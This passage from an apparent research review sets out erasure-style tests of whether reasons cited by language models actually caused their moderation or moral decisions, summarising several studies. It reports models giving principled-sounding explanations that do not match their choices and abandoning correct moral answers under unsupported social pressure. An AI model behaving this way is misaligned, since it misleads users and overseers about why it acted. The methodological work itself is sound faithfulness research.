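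Weng and colleagues also changed the policy's meaning by replacing a strict version with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations". This changed between 32.0% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes across all five models, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy.

In the paper's figures, the largest effect of a change in wording is about a third of the smallest effect of a change in meaning, though the paper describes the models' reactions to the two as comparable in strength. This gap is encouraging for erasure tests, because deleting an influential clause should have a much larger effect than paraphrasing it. However, the lenient policy changed the standard throughout, and a single clause may matter much less. If deleting clause A changed 6% of Claude Haiku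 4.5's verdicts, that would be no more than the effect of moving the exceptions.

A tester cannot reuse this threshold across models or policies. The sets of cases in which two models changed their verdicts overlapped by less than 20%. With a different base policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate went from the smallest among the four smaller models to the largest.

Adding version numbers and notes from a review committee, which should be irrelevant, also changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts. Noise could account for much of the highest figure, from GPT-5.4-mini, but most of the changes were from safe to unsafe. Weng and colleagues suggest that the models may have treated official-looking details as a sign of strictness. This matters when choosing a replacement function, because seemingly neutral text could make a moderation model more likely to remove a post and so hide part of the effect of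 losing clause A.

### Reversing a rule or opposing the model's default

Reversing a rule shows what a model does under the opposite instruction, which deleting the rule does not. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) reverses rules that decide which of two values takes priority. In one request, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest that night without professional help. One version of the instructions tells the model to protect against harm first, even if the answer is less complete. The other tells it to give the fully useful answer, even at some risk.

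In experiments with a 26-clause constitution, Che and Wu reversed the clause under test and kept the rest of the policy fixed. They used three wordings of each clause and five clause orders so that no single wording or position would determine the results. Another model scored how well each response preserved the two values.

The study is mainly about how models represent values internally and does not report how often a reversal changed the response, but one of its baselines gives some indication. The baseline predicts whether a response will violate the instruction only from which value the instruction favours, so it would do no better than guessing if a model followed both versions equally well. On three pairs of values, including honesty against wellbeing, it scored above 0.875 for several models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both versions produced similar numbers of clear-cut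 responses, this means that the models violated one version more than two thirds of the time, mostly favouring the same value whichever one the instruction put first.

A model's default can therefore hide a clause's influence or be mistaken for it. Suppose a policy puts privacy before autonomy, and a model refuses to share a friend's secret with a confidence of 0.90. Deleting the clause lowers this only to 0.88. If reversing the clause lowers it to 0.20, the model does respond to the rule, but its default already favoured privacy. If reversing the clause also leaves confidence at 0.88, the model probably ignores the rule, even if it cites it. (The numbers are invented.)

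In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B decide whether to allow or remove medical claims and possibly hateful posts. The models decided first without a policy, to establish their defaults, and then with a policy that was either more permissive or more restrictive than the default. The researchers tested the permissive policy on items the model had removed and the restrictive policy on items it had allowed. The policies changed between 10.2% and 80.0% of these decisions. The lowest figure was for Llama when the restrictive policy required it to remove unproven medical claims.

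Some of the unchanged decisions were probably correct, although Barreto and colleagues interpret them as resistance to the policy. The restrictive test included every claim that the model had allowed, even though the policy also permits claims with mainstream scientific support. If the model kept allowing such a claim, they counted this as a failure to override the default. The percentages therefore understate how often the models followed the policies.

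An erasure test also reveals little when the policy matches what the model would do by default. A tester can learn more from posts that the model would have treated differently without the policy.

### Removing rules that a model already follows

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) removed rules from prompts about grade appeals, mortgage applications and emergency medical care. Eight models made each decision and listed the rules they had used. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672, below the required 680. Some prompts added an emotional story about the applicant's housing problems. The comparison prompts added an irrelevant passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden.

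The policies included rules that made such stories inadmissible. Chun and Elkins deleted these rules and tested whether the stories then had more influence. The table shows the percentage-point difference in approval rates between prompts with an emotional story and prompts with a neutral passage.

| Position of the story | Rules against stories kept | Rules against stories removed |
|---|---|---|
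| In a separate section | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Among the facts of the case | +1.1 | +2.4 |

On average, removing the rules increased the stories' influence by 0.9 points. Chun and Elkins consider all of these effects negligible, but the 95% confidence interval for the largest runs from −1.1 to 5.8 points, so a moderate effect remains possible.

If a model had cited the rule against hardship stories, that citation would probably have scored low on comprehensiveness in a deletion test. The score could be low even if the model gave hardship stories no weight, because it may have learned in training to disregard them, and the minimum credit score was still enough to refuse the mortgage. Chun and Elkins did not delete the credit score rule, which would have tested the refusal more directly.

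The study has two controls that would also be useful in an erasure test. For one of them, Chun and Elkins changed a decisive fact, such as raising the credit score to 700, to check that the models could change their decisions at all. The models gave the right answer in 82.2% of these cases. Without this check, an unchanged decision might only mean that the model always gives the same answer.

They also tried unusual thresholds, such as a minimum credit score of 723, which models are unlikely to have learned in training. The three models they tested made every decision correctly. If the usual thresholds would have led to different decisions, this is good evidence that the models used the rules in the prompt. A tester could give clause A an unusual limit and choose a post that breaks that limit but is within the usual one.

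### The same principles in different models

The effect of a clause also depends on how the model interprets it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same written principles and asked which of two chatbot responses each principle favoured. When two different models both considered a principle applicable, they chose the same response 73.0% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement did not come from differences between models.

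A result for one model may therefore not hold for another, even if both use the same policy. If a website replaces its moderation model, it needs to repeat the erasure tests. It also cannot use a cheaper model to estimate how much clause A matters to the model it deploys.

Clifford and colleagues also compared two ways of combining principles. In one, a model received the full list and chose a response. In the other, a model applied each principle separately and the majority choice was used. The two methods agreed only 73.4% of the time, rising to 78.4% after the researchers removed weak principles and rewrote unclear ones.

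This matters for sufficiency because applying one principle at a time resembles keeping only one clause of a policy. A clause that favours "remove" on its own can still have little influence on the decision under the full policy, where the model has to resolve conflicts that the text leaves open. The figures may be worse than they would be for a real moderation policy, because a language model inferred these principles from people's choices, and many of the original principles were vague or rarely applied.

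### A clause-level test

The design below combines controls from these studies to test whether one cited clause influenced a decision, though none of the papers used this exact procedure. The repeated runs and paraphrases come from Weng and colleagues. The removal of specific rules and the length-matched neutral text come from Chun and Elkins. The deletion of an uncited clause is adapted from the random baseline in earlier erasure research.

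The tester first submits the post with the full policy and records the decision. Like Majumdar and colleagues, the tester asks for the citation in a later message, so that the request cannot affect the decision. The tester then submits the same post with each edited policy and measures the model's confidence in the original decision. In this example, the model has cited clause A for removing the post, and the figures are invented.

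| Policy the model receives | Confidence in "remove" | Fall from 0.90 | Rival explanation the control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy, repeated | 0.89 | 0.01 | Results vary between runs |
| Clause A deleted | 0.58 | 0.32 | (Main test) |
| Uncited clause of equal length deleted | 0.86 | 0.04 | Any deletion has this effect |
| Clause A replaced with neutral text of equal length | 0.62 | 0.28 | The policy is shorter or has a gap |
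| Clause A paraphrased | 0.85 | 0.05 | The model reacts to wording |

The citation passes here because confidence falls by about 0.30 whether the tester deletes or replaces clause A, while the other edits have little effect. Subtracting the largest control effect from the smaller of the two falls gives a cautious estimate of 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23.

If repeating the prompt, deleting an uncited clause or paraphrasing clause A had also lowered confidence by about 0.30, the rival explanation in that row could account for the main result. But if confidence had stayed near 0.90 with the neutral text in place, the fall after deletion would probably have come from the gap it left rather than from the missing ban.

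The tester should try several uncited clauses, because one of them may also be relevant to the post. The tester should also try at least two neutral texts, in case one makes the model stricter. People should check that the paraphrase keeps the clause's scope, force and exceptions.

The same controls work for sufficiency. The tester keeps only clause A, then replaces it in turn with an uncited clause, the neutral text and the paraphrase. Clause A should support the decision better than the uncited clause or the neutral text, and about as well as its paraphrase.

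A few runs of each version may be enough if the model returns probabilities. If it returns only decisions, the tester has to estimate its confidence from how often it chooses "remove", which takes more runs. For a model that removes the post in about 90% of runs, 30 runs of each version give a standard error of about 0.08 for the difference in removal rate between two versions, so a fall of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. With 300 runs of each version, the standard error is about 0.025.

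If deleting clause A has little effect, three more edits can help explain why. Deleting A along with any other clauses that ban the post tests whether those clauses were enough without A. Removing the whole policy shows whether the model would take the post down by default. Reversing clause A, so that the policy permits harassment, shows whether the model responds to the rule at all.

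## Evidence from decisions that appeal to a moral principle

Both erasure scores are hard to calculate for a principle that a model learned in training and that is not in its prompt. A limited literature search found no study that calculated either score for a moral principle cited by a model. Most studies of moral explanations compare what models write with what they choose, without deleting anything.

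### Erasure scores for moral language

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a study, though it deletes words from the post being judged. It used 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. Annotators labelled them according to Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs such as care and harm or fairness and cheating, and highlighted the words that expressed each concern. The researchers trained small classifiers to give these words more attention. They then measured comprehensiveness by deleting each classifier's rationale, and sufficiency by keeping only the rationale.

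The table shows results for BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model. Agreement is the share of comments in which the model's rationale and the human highlights overlapped by more than half.

| Task and training | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, ordinary training | 0.761 | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Hate speech, with moral highlights | 0.836 | 0.153 | 0.043 |
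| Moral category, ordinary training | 0.235 | 0.845 | 0.055 |
| Moral category, with moral highlights | 0.240 | 0.906 | 0.056 |

On hate speech, training with the moral highlights made the rationales more like people's and slightly improved sufficiency, but it worsened comprehensiveness. Vargas and colleagues describe the new rationales as more faithful, but only the sufficiency score supports this. An earlier system that learned from highlights of hateful words, not moral ones, did better on both comprehensiveness (0.454) and sufficiency (−0.036). Vargas and colleagues treat its negative sufficiency as a sign of instability, although lower is better for this score. The comparison is rough because the two systems come from separate experiments, but it gives no reason to think that moral highlights produce more faithful rationales.

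Comprehensiveness was much higher when the task was to name the moral category. This shows dependence on the deleted words but not good judgement, because a multilingual model scored 0.642 on the same task even though its labels were exactly right for only 27% of comments. As with *HateXplain*, deletion removes evidence about the post but not the principle.

For *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) collected similar highlights for 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. They asked two language models to detect hate speech, name the moral concern and quote the words that expressed it. Overlap between the quoted words and the human highlights ranged from 0.10 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. They did not delete the quoted words and ask again, so neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness has been measured on this dataset. Overlap is a poor substitute for these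 scores because, as Carton and colleagues point out, rationales that resemble human ones may not score well.

### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared the moral reasons that models gave with the actions they chose, without deleting any text. They presented 13 models with six classic dilemmas, including whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife and whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth. The models produced more than 600 responses in total, answering directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or in the role of a moral philosopher.

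Other language models then sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the first two stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those at the middle two from social expectations and rules, and those at the last two from abstract principles such as universal rights. About half of human adults reason mainly at Stage 4 and about a fifth at Stages 5 and 6. By comparison, 86% of the models' responses were at Stages 5 and 6. The true share may be higher, because another chart in the paper shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall Stage 4 figure of 10%.

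The stage of the reasoning was associated with the choice of action (Cramér's V = 0.61, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave Stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices more typical of Stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling. They suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this with their evidence.

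A model's stated reason can be faithful even if it doesn't match the choice. Suppose a model decides that the doctor should tell the truth because every patient has a right to it. The reason is an abstract principle, but the choice follows an ordinary rule. Kasat and colleagues label rule-breaking as the "principled" action in one of their charts, so by that standard this response would be a mismatch, even if the model made the choice because of the patient's right.

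A match between a model's decision and the principle it cites is also not enough to show that the principle influenced the decision. The stolen drug is a standard textbook case, and a model may have learned both the usual answer (steal it) and the usual justification (life matters more than property). The two would match even if the justification had no effect on the answer. A tester could check for an effect by changing the story so that the drug no longer works. If the model still recommends the theft, its answer did not depend on the value of the wife's life.

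The pooled association of 0.61 may also come partly from differences between the dilemmas. Nearly all models broke the rule in three of them and followed it in the doctor's case. If every response to one dilemma gave Stage 6 reasons and broke the rule, and every response to another gave Stage 5 reasons and followed it, Cramér's V would be 1 even if no model's reasons affected its choice. Average stages differed little between dilemmas, so these differences probably don't explain the whole association. But for most individual models, the share of rule-breaking did not rise steadily with the stage. An association calculated separately within each dilemma would be better evidence.

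### The trouble with model judges

The stages depend on the models that assigned them. Kasat and colleagues compared three judges, which gave similar average stages (5.42 for GPT-4, 5.47 for Claude Sonnet and 5.35 for Llama 3). The judges could still have disagreed about individual responses. If one judge gave Stage 5 to half the responses and Stage 6 to the rest, and another did the reverse, both would average 5.5 but they would disagree on every response.

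The judges may also give higher scores to answers that use moral vocabulary. They were trained in much the same way as the models they assessed, and such training encourages language that resembles Kohlberg's highest stages. Kasat and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend checking the stages against human ratings. They argue that a general tendency to score too high could not explain why each model's stages were so consistent across dilemmas. However, a judge that responds to style could produce that consistency, because a model that mentions dignity and rights in every answer would get similar scores every time.

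A test of a cited principle is safer if it avoids grading the model's reasoning. A tester can record which principle the model names, change the case, and count how often the verdict changes. A judge then only has to recognise the verdict, which is much easier than grading the reasoning.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Models can also reach the same verdict as people while naming different principles. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and seven models for a verdict and a reason on 500 questions selected from ETHICS, a collection of short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of the questions.

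For two kinds of question, annotators could choose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, honesty and keeping promises. The table gives the average overlap between two sets of choices. Overlap is the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Type of question | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and all models |
|---|---|---|---|
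| Everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |

The overlap between people and models is low, as is the overlap between people, so most of the shortfall from a perfect overlap of 1 reflects how many principles can fit the same case. The leading models agreed with one another much more than people did, but this is not evidence that their reasons were faithful, because they may have learned similar ways of explaining a verdict.

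The differences were clearer when annotators had to choose a single description of an excuse. In one question, a driver who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across all such questions, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

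Machidon and colleagues compare only words and verdicts, and stress that a stated reason is not evidence of what caused the verdict. Editing the case could provide such evidence. If the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as irrelevant but would no longer involve a crime. If a model still rejects the excuse, it didn't need the theft to reach its verdict, even though it cited the theft as what was wrong. If it now accepts the excuse, its verdict did depend on the theft, and "morally wrong" was an odd but faithful description of its reason.

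### Predicting the next decision

An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help someone predict its decision in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model decides the first case and explains its decision.
2. A second model sees this case and the decision, but not the explanation, and predicts what the first model will decide in the other case.
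3. The second model predicts again with the explanation.
4. The first model decides the other case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictor models from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, or about 35%. A negative gain would mean that the explanations misled the predictors. The test swaps details of a case without deleting any, so it produces neither a sufficiency nor a comprehensiveness score.

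All 18 models had positive gains overall, but the gain varied a lot by subject. It was highest for predicting diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for dilemmas based on the Moral Machine experiment (6.0%), in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

Mayne and colleagues warn that the datasets differ in too many ways to support firm conclusions about the gap. Several of these differences could have lowered the moral figure without making moral explanations less faithful:

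- **How the cases differ.** Two diabetes patients differed in at most two listed features, so an explanation that names blood glucose as decisive tells the predictor what to check. Paired dilemmas had the same types of people in different numbers. "The car should stay on course" gives little guidance about what happens when the numbers change.
- **Ties.** In one dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to choose. This may be perfectly faithful, but it cannot help anyone predict the next choice.
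- **The prompt.** The wording of the dilemmas asked for a one-word answer, and the formatting instructions then asked for a detailed assessment.
- **Weaker models.** Six of the 18 models, all of them Gemma 3 or small Qwen 3 models, had negative gains on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had −30.4%. The average for the other models was presumably above 6.0%.

Other results suggest that the explanations were also part of the problem. Across all seven datasets, a model's own explanation usually helped predictors more than an explanation from a different model that had made the same decision. This advantage was 4.6 percentage points for breast cancer but only 0.9 for the dilemmas, so the moral explanations contained little specific to the model that gave them. Gains were also low in a separate test on questions about social stereotypes (9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B), which is consistent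 with Matton and colleagues' results on similar questions.

### A principle of inaction

One pair of dilemmas shows how a cited principle can fail. In the first, a car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill its four male passengers, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people and that pedestrians deserve strong protection even when they cross illegally.

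In the second dilemma, the passengers were women and the pedestrians were men. Both cited reasons still favoured the barrier, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5, which had appealed to a principle of not actively causing harm, also chose to swerve.

This resembles a sufficiency test because the cited reasons stayed in place while an uncited detail changed, and the decision changed too. The obvious explanation is that both models preferred to spare the women. But each model answered each version only once, and Mayne and colleagues chose the example because it was misleading, so the result could be partly due to chance.

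The swap doesn't test whether inaction was necessary. To test that, the tester would restore the original passengers and pedestrians and change which outcome requires swerving. The car would now hit the female pedestrians if it stayed on course and the barrier if it swerved. If GPT-5.2 still chose the barrier, the preference for staying on course was not needed for its original choice, although protecting pedestrians might have been. If GPT-5.2 now chose to hit the pedestrians, inaction did influence its original choice, and gender may have too.

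### Approval as an unstated reason

A model's moral verdict can also depend on what it is told other people think. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added a remark that experts or most people favoured one answer. The remarks contained no evidence, and they supported the benchmark's answer in some runs and opposed it in others.

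| Effect of a strong remark | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model abandons a correct answer | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Model corrects a wrong answer | 40.2% | 36.8% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models follow moral pressure whether it is right or wrong, but this result could simply reflect chance-level performance. Before any remark, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. A model whose answers are unrelated to the benchmark's has no basis for treating a push towards the benchmark differently from a push away from it. The leading models in the study by Machidon and colleagues did far better on questions from the same collection, so the result may not hold for current models or for other ways of asking.

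The size of the effect is harder to dismiss, although it varied widely between models. Misleading remarks overturned 10.4% of correct moral answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 68.2% from GPT-4o mini. Even when models' confidence in their first answer was above 0.9, they abandoned 41.2% of correct moral answers.

The study adds text and does not examine stated reasons, but it suggests a simple erasure test. Suppose a user mentions that most people consider an act wrong, and the model agrees because the act "betrays a friend's trust". The tester can delete the remark about most people from the prompt. If the verdict changes, the model depended on the remark but did not mention it in its explanation. Betrayal may still have played a part, and the tester would have to edit the story to check.

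### Moral concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look for a principle in a model's internal activity. In probing, they train a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as harm, from the numbers the model computes as it reads a case. A successful probe shows that those numbers contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it to decide. The same question arises for Che and Wu's work on how models represent the values in a constitution.

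Ablation is closer to erasure because the tester switches off part of the model and measures what changes. Kasat and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schacht and Lanquillon, who used ablation to identify groups of neurons specialised for different moral foundations. If a model calls a request unfair and refuses it, a tester could switch off the neurons associated with fairness, submit the request again, and compare the result with what happens when an equal number of other neurons are switched off.

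A changed decision could have two explanations. The model might no longer object to unfair treatment, or it might no longer notice that the treatment is unequal. The tester could ask the altered model to describe how the request treats each person. If it describes the inequality correctly and now helps, the ablation probably weakened its objection without affecting its ability to notice the inequality.

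### Testing "I refused because it would be deceptive"

A tester who has no access to a model's internals can still edit the facts that make an act deceptive. Suppose a user is selling a car that was in a serious crash, and asks a chatbot to tell a buyer that the car has never been in an accident. The chatbot replies, "I refused because it would be deceptive."

Deception roughly means trying to make someone believe something one knows to be false. The simplest way to make the message true is to say that the car has never crashed, but this also removes the financial harm to the buyer, and either change could explain why the chatbot now helps. The tester therefore needs versions that separate deception from harm. The refusal rates below are invented.

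| Version of the request | Deceptive? | Harmful to the recipient? | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: the message hides the crash from a buyer | Yes | Yes | 0.92 |
| The car has never crashed | No | No | 0.03 |
| The message hides the crash, but the car is a free film prop that nobody will drive | Yes | No | 0.80 |
| The message admits the crash and presses an inexperienced buyer to pay double the car's value | No | Yes | 0.15 |
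| The message is a line for a character in a play | No | No | 0.06 |

The fourth version removes the deception but keeps a harm, and refusals fall by 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77. This drop corresponds to comprehensiveness. The third version keeps the deception but removes most of the harm, and refusals fall by only 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, which corresponds to sufficiency. With these results, the stated reason does well on both tests. The line for a play also shows that a false sentence is not enough to cause a refusal when nobody is meant to believe it.

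If the third and fourth rates were reversed, harm to the buyer would be the better explanation, and "deceptive" would describe the case without explaining the decision. Deception and harm can never be fully separated, though. A buyer who knows about the crash can walk away, so admitting it removes some of the harm as well as the deception.

Deleting the sentence about the crash would be less informative. The chatbot could not then know that the message was false, so it might help regardless of whether it had originally objected to deception, fraud or unsafe cars.

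Each version also has to make sense as a whole. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that changes one fact at a time, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, and an executive on an entry-level salary. Here, if a version says the car "has never crashed" but still mentions a bill for crash repairs, the chatbot may refuse because the user seems to be lying. If the user mentions that a drama teacher set the play as homework, the teacher's authority might by itself reduce refusals, so the tester should put a similar endorsement in every version or in none. Repeated runs and paraphrases are as necessary here as for a policy clause.

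As in the rent example, more than one principle could still explain a clean result. A rule against fraud in sales would produce the same five refusal rates if the chatbot applied it broadly enough to cover the film prop. Distinguishing the candidate rules requires cases where they would lead to different decisions. One is deception without a false statement, such as a message that truthfully praises the car's new paint so that the buyer won't ask what is underneath. Another is deception outside commerce, such as an invented excuse to keep a colleague away from a meeting. If the chatbot refuses both requests, a general objection to deception becomes a more likely explanation than a rule about sales.

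The chatbot might also help a user lie to a friend about a surprise party. Its explanation, "because it would be deceptive", would then be incomplete by the standard of self-consistent sufficiency, because it applies to both the surprise party and the car, yet the chatbot treats them differently. The chatbot may still have a principle against deception that allows exceptions for harmless and welcome surprises. A fuller reason would be that the message deceives someone who would object, and the tester can check that version by making the buyer a friend who enjoys being fooled.
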